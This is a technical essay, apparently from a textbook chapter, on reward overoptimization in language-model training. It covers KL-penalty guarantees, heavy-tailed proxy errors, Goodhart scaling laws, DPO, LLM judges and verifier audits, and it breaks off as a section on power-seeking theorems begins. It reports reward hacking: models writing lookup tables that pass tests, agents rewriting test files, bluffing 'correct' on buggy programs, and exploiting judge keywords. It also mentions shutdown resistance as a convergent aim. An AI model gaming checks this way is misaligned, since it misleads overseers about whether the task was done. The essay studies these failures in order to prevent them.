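$\eta_i$ is the list of visit counts for policy $\pi_i$, and $\|R_{\text{proxy}}\|$ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, excluding any part that can't affect how policies rank. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance moved. In the example it is 0.75 on the first stretch and 0.14 along the edge. With $\theta$ at 71°, the right side is 0.71, so training stops at the edge. A developer who believed the angle was at most 10° would get 0.13 on the right, continue training, and end with only lookup tables.

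If $\theta$ is an upper bound, the rule stops training before the true reward falls. It can also stop much too early, since it guards against every true reward within that angle. Karwowski and colleagues tested it on small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

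Their training runs began from a random policy, as AlphaZero's did, but a pretrained model starts closer to the edge. If the coding model begins with 90% honest solutions, 5% lookup tables and 5% failures, it reaches the edge at about 92% honest solutions. Training up to that point is safe but adds less than two percentage points, and any further training does harm. Stopping at the right time therefore matters more when the starting policy is better.

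Applying the rule to a language model, however, requires visit counts over an enormous number of possible texts and a trustworthy value for $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest approximating the counts from samples and estimating $\theta$ with expert judgement. Developers do stop early, but they choose when by observing training, as DeepSeek did with R1's preference rewards.

### What a KL penalty can guarantee

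RLHF limits optimisation in another way, by charging the policy for moving away from a reference:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution is the policy $\pi^*$ in the formula behind DPO, with $Z$ as its rescaling constant. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this with one identity:

$$\beta \log Z - \Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) = \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

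The right side is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Every other policy therefore scores below the maximum, $\beta \log Z$.

For a reward of 0 or 1, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) shows that the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$, and that no output can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was. This factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 72 billion at $\beta = 0.04$, which *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives as a typical value for RL with verifiable rewards. If the starting model passed only by writing a lookup table, and did so once in a billion attempts, the optimal policy would write one about 99% of the time. A penalty that weak offers almost no protection at the optimum, although real training may stop well short of it.

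Whether even a strong penalty protects the true reward depends on the proxy's errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as the true reward plus an error and ask how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ax}$ as $x$ grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

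Suppose the errors give the proxy a heavy tail, so that a response scores above $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses achieves the same increase with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Making the high scores even larger and proportionally rarer can bring the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero while keeping the same increase.

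This trick doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of exceeding $x$ is $e^{-x}$, each of the same two policies gains about 10 points and requires about 10 nats.

In the heavy-tailed case, nearly all responses stay as they were, so the true reward barely changes while the proxy grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". But they also proved that if the true reward is unbounded, and both it and the error are light-tailed and independent of each other, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

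To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings with unusually high scores also found nothing dangerous. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13 nats, and its average score would rise by only about 0.03.

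This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the models were small and the researchers could measure the scores but not the errors. The heavy-tailed theorem also proves only that bad policies exist, and training might never find them.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, overoptimization shouldn't happen, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had already measured it. Given the light tails, Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

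### When errors depend on quality

They give an example in which dependence does harm. The true reward is normally distributed with variance 1. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the average, but adds an error with mean zero and variance 4 to the rest. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, because a large error is more common than an equally large true reward. As the selection threshold rises, the expected true reward of the selected responses falls back to the average, even though the error is light-tailed and unbiased.

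*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* studies dependence more systematically. It models optimisation as keeping only the responses with proxy scores above a threshold $m$, then raises $m$. In the first case, the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. For large $m$, the expected true reward is approximately

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\; m$$

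With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the fraction is 0.67 for independent errors, 0.60 for $c = 1$ and 0.75 for $c = -0.5$. The true reward keeps rising in all three cases. The paper calls this "benign" because selection still helps even though the correlation between proxy and true reward disappears among the selected responses.

The result assumes that the true reward varies more than the error, and it can fail otherwise. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the fraction is −0.25, so harder selection lowers the true reward even without a heavy tail. A reward model whose largest errors favour bad answers could behave like this.

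The second case combines a light-tailed true reward with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the true reward is small. Extreme selection then drives the true reward to its minimum, rather than returning it to its average as it does with independent errors. Surprisingly, a lighter error tail makes the fall faster. If the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks like $1/x^2$, the true reward falls like $1/m^2$, and if it shrinks like $1/x^3$, the true reward falls like $1/m^3$. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that measuring a proxy's tail isn't enough to establish that the proxy is safe.

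### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a pessimistic conclusion even though it assumes the true reward lies between −1 and 1. In its model, a designer fixes a proxy reward that scores outcomes. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

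They compare two baselines. An agent that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as a robot with an untrained network, falls over and does no harm. A highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward rearranges the world to suit it, which is probably much worse. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between these two levels. To stay above it, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

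$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{KL}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger) \,\|\, \text{Bern}(v)\big)$$

$\text{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, and $v$ is a number near zero that reflects how badly the arbitrary reward turns out. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and $p$ is the largest of these chances. The factor $1/p$ appears because the agent may be unable to reach any particular safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify about $1/p$ of them.

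With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $v = 0.01$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. The 33,000 rankings behind InstructGPT's reward model contained at most about 600,000 bits, since ranking nine responses conveys at most 18.5 bits. Marklund and colleagues think realistic values would be far higher, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes.

That estimate assumes that one outcome's reward gives no information about another's, but real reward models generalise. If a model learns that people dislike blackouts in one city, it can guess how they feel about blackouts in another. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with equal rewards, and argue that $p$ may be just as small for a group as for a single outcome. But the extension still assumes that the groups are independent. The bound also counts information from any source, and a pretrained model has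 learned a great deal about what people want before it is trained on any rankings. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against proxies built from scratch than against those built on language models.

Their model also supports limiting optimisation. Their "Goldilocks' law" concerns an agent with a KL penalty that holds it near the uninformed policies. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some penalty strength do better than the uninformed baseline, however few bits the designer can supply, but the theorem doesn't give the strength.

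Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, provide a rule for setting it. In their model, rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the designer has $M$ comparisons, and the policy may move $K$ nats from its reference. The true gain is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

where $q$ is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. Moving further than the logarithm allows can't raise this ceiling. With 300,000 comparisons and $q = 1$, the limit is about 13 nats, and doubling it would take roughly 180 billion comparisons.

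### What happened to the penalty

Aouad and colleagues describe a fixed limit on divergence as the consensus approach in this research. Several published training recipes have moved away from it, at least for reasoning.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the KL term in its training objective but varied its strength by domain. DeepSeek found that for mathematics a weak penalty, or none, could improve performance. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a specialist model for catalyst chemistry, also kept the KL term, partly to prevent "exploitative outputs".

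| Recipe | KL penalty | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Kept | Fine-tuned model |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Weakened to 0.001 | Latest policy, updated every 400 steps |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varied by domain, weak or absent for mathematics | Reference policy |
| GLM-5, reasoning stage (2026) | Removed | None |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Used for distillation | Teacher models |
| *CatalyticMLLM* | Kept | Fine-tuned model |

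Updating the reference after each stage of training weakens the guarantee just as shrinking $\beta$ does. If each stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probabilities from the previous stage by $e^{r/\beta}$. After $k$ stages the total factor is $e^{kr/\beta}$, the same as for one stage with a penalty of $\beta/k$. In the earlier example, where the model initially wrote a lookup table once in a thousand attempts, one stage with a penalty of 0.5 limited the rate to 0.7%, but five such stages would raise it to 96%.

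Developers have good reasons to update the reference anyway. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a task where the starting model finds a best answer within six attempts on average. Standard policy-gradient training makes that answer exponentially rare before recovering it, even while the average reward rises. A strong penalty towards a recently updated reference prevents this, but a penalty towards the original model doesn't, because it has to be weak for the policy to improve much. The paper also shows that the methods behind the 2025 Kimi models have a similar effect to the strong penalty without using an explicit one.

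The penalty therefore now has a second use. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), it keeps the policy close to the version that generated the latest batch of samples, and removing it made training collapse when the reward arrived only at the end of an episode. This kind of penalty keeps each step small but does not limit the total distance the policy moves, and the theorems about proxy error need that limit. The penalty still serves its original purpose in RLHF. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as typical there because a policy may otherwise exploit errors in the reward model.

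Training on agent tasks makes another of Kwa and colleagues' assumptions less plausible. Their theorem for language models requires that each action lead to one definite next state, as adding a token to a text does. An agent that runs commands or searches the web can't fully control the result, so it may be unable to produce the rare, extreme outcomes that the proof relies on. All of these theorems also assume a fixed proxy, but DeepSeek-V4's proxy changes during training because the model grades itself. A changing proxy isn't necessarily bad, since Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy during training to get around their own result.

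### Passing without solving

A pass-or-fail reward can't have a heavy tail, because no response can score above 1. Kwa and colleagues note that any bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. To raise its average reward from 0.2 to 0.7, a policy has to change at least half of its responses, so a few extreme scores can't produce the increase.

Bounding a reward can also make it less accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. If its developers bound the reward for each trade, the agent can receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

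Models can still game the reward because very different behaviours can earn the same reward of 1. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe models that guess the right answer and then invent the reasoning, as well as agents that rewrite the tests. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the score from gaps in the environment that let an agent bypass the task. An agent that can edit the test file can still bypass the task after the score is fixed.

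The closed-form optimum predicts that this kind of gaming should dominate on tasks that the starting model games more often than it solves honestly. Honest solutions and lookup tables that pass the tests have the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and their ratio stays what it was in the starting model. If the starting model solves a task honestly 10% of the time and games it 0.1% of the time, lookup tables make up only about 1% of the optimal policy's output, even when the penalty is very weak. If the task is so hard that honest solutions appear only once in 100,000 attempts, and the model still games it 0.1% of the time, lookup tables make up about 99% of the output under the same weak penalty.

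Without a penalty, this prediction no longer follows, because every policy that always passes is optimal, whether it writes honest solutions, lookup tables or a mixture. Which of these policies the model learns depends on how training proceeds, and none of these theorems describes that.

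## Measured curves of reward overoptimization

A developer who trains against a reward model needs to know how far training can go before the true reward starts to fall. The theorems on proxy rewards give this limit only in terms of quantities that are hard to measure, such as the angle between two rewards or the tail of the error distribution. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured directly how the true reward rises and then falls, and found simple formulas that fit the curves. They used best-of-n sampling and RLHF, the methods of 2022, and later researchers have looked for the same curves under newer methods.

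### A reward model in place of people

Drawing the curve takes the true reward of a great many responses from every stage of training. Human judgments on that scale would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They took InstructGPT's reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, and treated its score as the true reward. This was the "gold" model. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, served as proxies. Each experiment had four steps:

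1. A policy fine-tuned from GPT-3, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt.
2. The gold model marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers kept for testing.
3. A proxy learned to predict those preferences.
4. The researchers optimised the policy against the proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores.

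They set the starting policy's average reward to zero and scaled the gold rewards to have a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting average.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the highest proxy score was 0.90, for a response about a tornado with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it went to a response about a pothole, which had a higher gold score than "A sponge". Results for single prompts are this erratic, so the curves are averages over many prompts.

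The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. It doesn't measure the gold model's errors in predicting labelers' preferences, or account for the fact that labelers may prefer a response that only looks good. Reward models also tend to make similar mistakes, so results with a gold model may not carry over to people.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward $R$ followed a different formula for each method:

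$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the gain fades and reverses. Each method has its own pair of coefficients.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a value of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at the maximum.) The gold reward returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large.

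For reinforcement learning, the slope of the reward curve is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the reward is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The reward returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

Suppose that for best-of-n $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. These are illustrative values, not fitted ones. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so each number of responses corresponds to a known distance:

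| Responses drawn | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 16 responses. The developer would have to draw about 24 million to lose all of it.

If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.24 for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at 1.08, after the policy has moved 20 nats. If the true value of $\beta$ were 0.20, the peak would be at 55 nats. The same proportional error in the best-of-n example would move its peak only from 4 nats to 5.8. The position of the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a developer would need very accurate coefficients to choose a stopping point from the formula.

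### What the formulas predicted

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it correctly predicted later results. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats, and the formula still fit the results. In the example above, the gold reward falls from 0.95 to 0.66 between about 6 and 10 nats, so the test covered the part of the curve that matters most for safety.

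The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. The researchers fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. It can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, the only score a developer can see during ordinary training.

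The coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed and $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute $\alpha$ largely to regressional failure and $\beta$ largely to extremal failure, which occurs as the policy moves beyond the responses the proxy learned from.

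Proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Beyond that, more data helped, but the coefficients of the curves followed no clean pattern as the amount of data grew. Four passes through the same comparisons worked no better than one.

Policy size had surprisingly little effect on where gold reward peaked. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

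The formula also gives an estimate of the benefit of retraining the proxy. Suppose a developer divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal parts and trains a fresh proxy for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Each round raises the reward by as much as the first, so the peak reward after $k$ rounds is $k$ times the peak after one. Gao and colleagues expected this to stop holding when $k$ is large, and they did not test the two assumptions.

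### KL divergence as a measure of optimisation

KL divergence gave clean curves within one method but was misleading for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same gain. With the illustrative coefficients, a best-of-n policy at 10 nats is well past its peak, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning to the same distance is still improving.

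A model's KL divergence from its starting point can rise for reasons unrelated to the reward. Switching from British to American spelling, for example, raises it without making the answers better or worse. A small change that exploits a flaw in the proxy can affect answer quality far more. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

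"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also reports results for policies trained with various KL penalties. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty acted like early stopping, making training settle earlier on the same curve. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers warned that the finding could depend on their training settings.

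If this result holds more widely, the penalties that laboratories have since dropped were not improving the trade-off between distance from the starting model and true reward. A developer who removes the penalty can get the same result by stopping training at the right time, but has to know when that is.

### Preference training without a reward model

DPO and related methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but the true reward still rises and then falls with more optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. As a stand-in for the true reward, they measured how often GPT-4 rated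 a model's summary above the one in the dataset.

As the KL divergence grew, this win rate rose and then fell. Many runs with a weak penalty did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form the 2022 experiments found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show which formula describes it.

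The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest did so much less, and hardly at all with IPO. This may not contradict the earlier finding that policy size makes little difference, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, through the log ratio in the loss, and reward model size did matter in 2022.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to a gap in the training objective. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest when the trained model does too. The loss is the same whether A and B share all the probability or almost none of it, with the rest going to C, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can shift much of the probability to unjudged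 ones.

### Ensembles and model-written grades

One remedy for a faulty reward model is to train several and distrust responses on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this with a gold model, drawing up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Taking the lowest score or deducting points for disagreement removed the decline in gold reward under best-of-n sampling. Averaging the scores did not always remove it, and the gold reward still fell when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

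Under reinforcement learning, the cautious ensembles reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. A single reward model with three output heads limited overoptimization about as well as three separate models and needed much less compute. Neither kind of ensemble can correct a mistake that all its members make.

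Wang and colleagues note that when a language model does the grading, the grades reflect that model's blind spots, which a policy can learn to exploit. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser found, without being pointed towards them, that a judge was sensitive to certain keywords. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a result from the same work in which the exploited system passed all 47 contract-analysis cases, compared with 68.1% for a clean baseline.

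Over six rounds, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* compared an LLM judge of code quality with expert labels for 54 repositories. Four rounds of changes to the rubric and instructions did not raise the ceiling on the judge's accuracy. The last round kept the same rubric but made the judge write its reasons before its score, and agreement with the experts rose by five repositories, to 28. The judge still disagreed with the experts on almost half of the repositories, which gives a policy many errors to exploit.

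Neither work fits a curve to its results. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* argues that the tasks, evaluators and measures in existing studies differ too much to support a universal law. The studies can still reveal shared causes of failure.

### How much more data helps

The 2022 experiments did not show how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues at MIT answered this in September 2026 with an upper bound on the true gain, $\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2qM)\}}$, where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $q$ is the fraction of responses that suit the prompt. They model rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

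The proof bounds the gain in two ways and keeps the smaller bound. The first concerns the KL budget. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the reward of its choice is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality limits how much an average can rise when a distribution moves by $K$ nats. Applied here, it gives, for every positive number $t$,

$$\text{true gain} \;\leq\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

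The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second bound comes from the amount of data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and on average at most $2qM$ of them suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, then, the policy picks the largest of about $2qM$ normal draws, which has an expected value at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2qM)}$ above the mean.

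Aouad and colleagues also constructed datasets and proxies that come within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling when both budgets are large. The ceiling fits the early part of the 2022 curves because $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ is a straight line plotted against $d$. It then flattens and never falls. The ceiling limits the best any policy can do with the data, so it doesn't describe how much worse an overoptimized policy does.

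Extra data raises the ceiling only slightly because the ceiling depends on the number of comparisons through a logarithm. With $q = 1$, a tenfold increase from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the ceiling from $5.16\sigma$ to $5.59\sigma$, or about 8%, and the useful KL budget by only 2.3 nats.

The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired these responses to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached at any n.

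For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish it from the $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, the test favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the variation explained by the fits fell to around 95%.

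This is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but it doesn't confirm the height of the ceiling. Each fitted line had two free coefficients, so the fit tested only the line's shape. Best-of-n with 8,192 responses uses only 8 nats. If $q$ were 1, the data term would exceed 8 nats after about 1,500 comparisons, and more data would no longer raise the ceiling at that 8-nat budget. The measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, so either $q$ is far below 1 or the policies fell well short of the ceiling.

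Aouad and colleagues did not train any policy with gradient-based reinforcement learning. Their second method reweights the 8,192 responses to approximate the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Both methods therefore use only responses that the starting model wrote, whereas reinforcement learning can make a model produce responses that the starting model would almost never write. The researchers list policy training and tests with human preferences as future work.

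### Curves under automatic checks

The 2022 result could carry over to RL with verifiable rewards in some respects but not in others. The true reward might rise and fall in a curve of the same shape, the coefficients might again be predictable in advance, or KL divergence might again be a useful measure of optimisation. Experiments in 2026 with imperfect checkers give some evidence on each possibility.

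The shape is not universal. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models by reinforcement learning to add and subtract decimals. They could check every answer exactly, and they deliberately gave the training checker faults. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. With a faulty one, the result depended on the fault:

- When the checker made errors at random, or rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate.
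- When it accepted answers that were merely close, accuracy improved and then levelled off too low. By about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, so it gave the models nothing more to learn from.
- When it accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy collapsed almost to zero. The models wrote Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number.

Only the collapse resembles the 2022 curve. A pass-or-fail reward has no extreme scores for a model to pursue, but training on it can still ruin the model if a bad habit passes every time.

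In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found runs with almost the opposite shape. Their model must judge whether a program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm, or it can answer "correct", which no test can confirm. The reward is $b$ for "correct" and $r$ for a confirmed bug. A model that bluffs by answering "correct" on a buggy program therefore always receives $b$.

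Suppose a fraction $p$ of the model's attempts to show a bug succeed. The training algorithm compares each answer with the average for its group. In a group of $n$ answers of which $k$ are bluffs, a bluff beats the average by

$$\frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr)$$

Bluffing therefore becomes more common if $b > pr$, and honest attempts become more common if $b < pr$. Training on correct programs adds a push towards "correct" that is strong at first and then fades.

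The researchers ran their main tests on logic problems with the same structure. In one set of four runs, $p$ began at 0.77 and $r$ was about 1.23 times $b$, so an honest attempt earned on average 0.95 times as much as a bluff. Honesty started near 99% and fell to between 6% and 48%. But the checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model got better at producing them. Once $p$ reached about 0.87, an honest attempt earned 1.07 times as much as a bluff, and honesty recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs.

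In a control experiment, honest attempts were rewarded at random, at the same average rate as the checker rewarded them at the start of training. Every control run collapsed into bluffing. The random reward and the checker's reward had the same expected value before training but led to opposite results, so no curve based only on the starting model and its average reward could predict both.

Chance also affected the results, since one of two runs with $pr/b$ at 0.93 recovered and the other did not. Rewarding honest attempts more helped only up to a point. When $pr/b$ was 3, one code model went from recognising 80% of correct programs to 45%, and another went from 74% to 52%. These models are small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many conditions had only one or two runs.

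KL divergence plays little part in either set of results. Egashira and colleagues track accuracy over training steps, and Bottman and Oblomkov predict outcomes from the payoff ratio and the model's current success rate. The payoff ratio is more useful here than KL divergence because it determines which behaviour the next update favours, whereas KL divergence can be large whether the model is learning to find bugs or to bluff.

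The coefficients are the hardest part to transfer. In the 2022 work they depended on the size of the reward model, but a test suite has no comparable size. Its error rate may be a poor substitute, because Egashira and colleagues found that a checker with fewer errors could produce less accurate models. They took the checker that accepted answers close to the correct one and made it accept near misses only above the correct answer or only below it. The checker then made fewer errors, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

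The behaviour that the errors rewarded mattered more. Rewarding the word "Certainly" did much less harm than rewarding "python", because responses that began with "Certainly" still contained mostly sound arithmetic. The researchers measured this by checking whether responses with a given phrase were better or worse than average before training. Rewarding common phrases found in worse responses led to collapse, while rewarding those found in better responses led to a plateau. This measure comes closer to predicting the outcome than an error rate does, but it requires knowing what the checker gets wrong.

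### When the checker changes too

The 2022 estimate of the benefit of retraining assumed that each new proxy would be as good as the last. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) describes how that assumption can fail. Suppose a program succeeds only if it compiles and finds cheap routes, and a developer has a separate checker for each requirement. The developer audits the compilation checker by measuring how often it scores a successful program above a failed one, counting ties as half.

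Early in training, many failed programs don't compile, so a good compilation checker does well. Later, nearly every program compiles, and the remaining failures have bad routes. Even a perfect compilation checker gives these failures the same score as a success. If a share $s$ of the failures compile, the perfect checker's audit score is $1 - s/2$. The score is 0.92 when 16% of failures compile and 0.52, barely better than guessing, when 96% do.

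The same thing happened on school mathematics problems, where an answer had to be correct and in the required format. As the policy's success rate rose from 30% to 65%, the audit score of a perfect format checker fell from 0.92 to 0.52. A developer who trusted the audit would have replaced a working checker.

Retraining a checker on programs from improved policies can make it worse at detecting violations. In a further test, the policies wrote programs to analyse heart recordings within strict limits on time and memory. Cieślak and Łubiński began with checkers that recognised violations of these limits perfectly, then retrained them on the improved policies' programs, labelled by overall success. On the original policies' programs, the audit score for the limits alone fell from 1.00 to about 0.9 for neural networks, and to between 0.52 and 0.57 for checkers built from decision trees. Even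 with correct labels for the limits, one of the four checkers fell to 0.77, because the improved policies rarely broke the limits and the new data contained few violations to learn from.

Adding programs from the original policies to the new data kept all four at 1.00. The checkers in this test were small, and the researchers did not retrain one during live reinforcement learning. But the repair takes little extra work, since a developer only has to keep the failures that earlier versions of the model produced.

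## Power-seeking theorems

Some aims are useful for almost any goal. An agent that plans delivery routes and an agent that writes reports will both do better if they stay switched on, keep their computing resources and leave their options open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that intelligent agents with very different goals would therefore tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, a claim known as *instrumental convergence*. If it is true, people can predict important behavior in a future AI system, such as resistance to shutdown, without knowing its goals.

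Power-seeking theorems try to prove versions of the claim that agents with a wide range of goals will tend to seek power. The early theorems are about agents that maximise a reward over a long future, which describes AlphaZero much better than InstructGPT.

### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the first formal theory of the tendency, and a revised version appeared in 2021. They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure an agent's power in a state $s$, they take many possible reward functions $R$, find the best total reward the agent could get from $s$ under each one, and average the results:

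$$\text{Power}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

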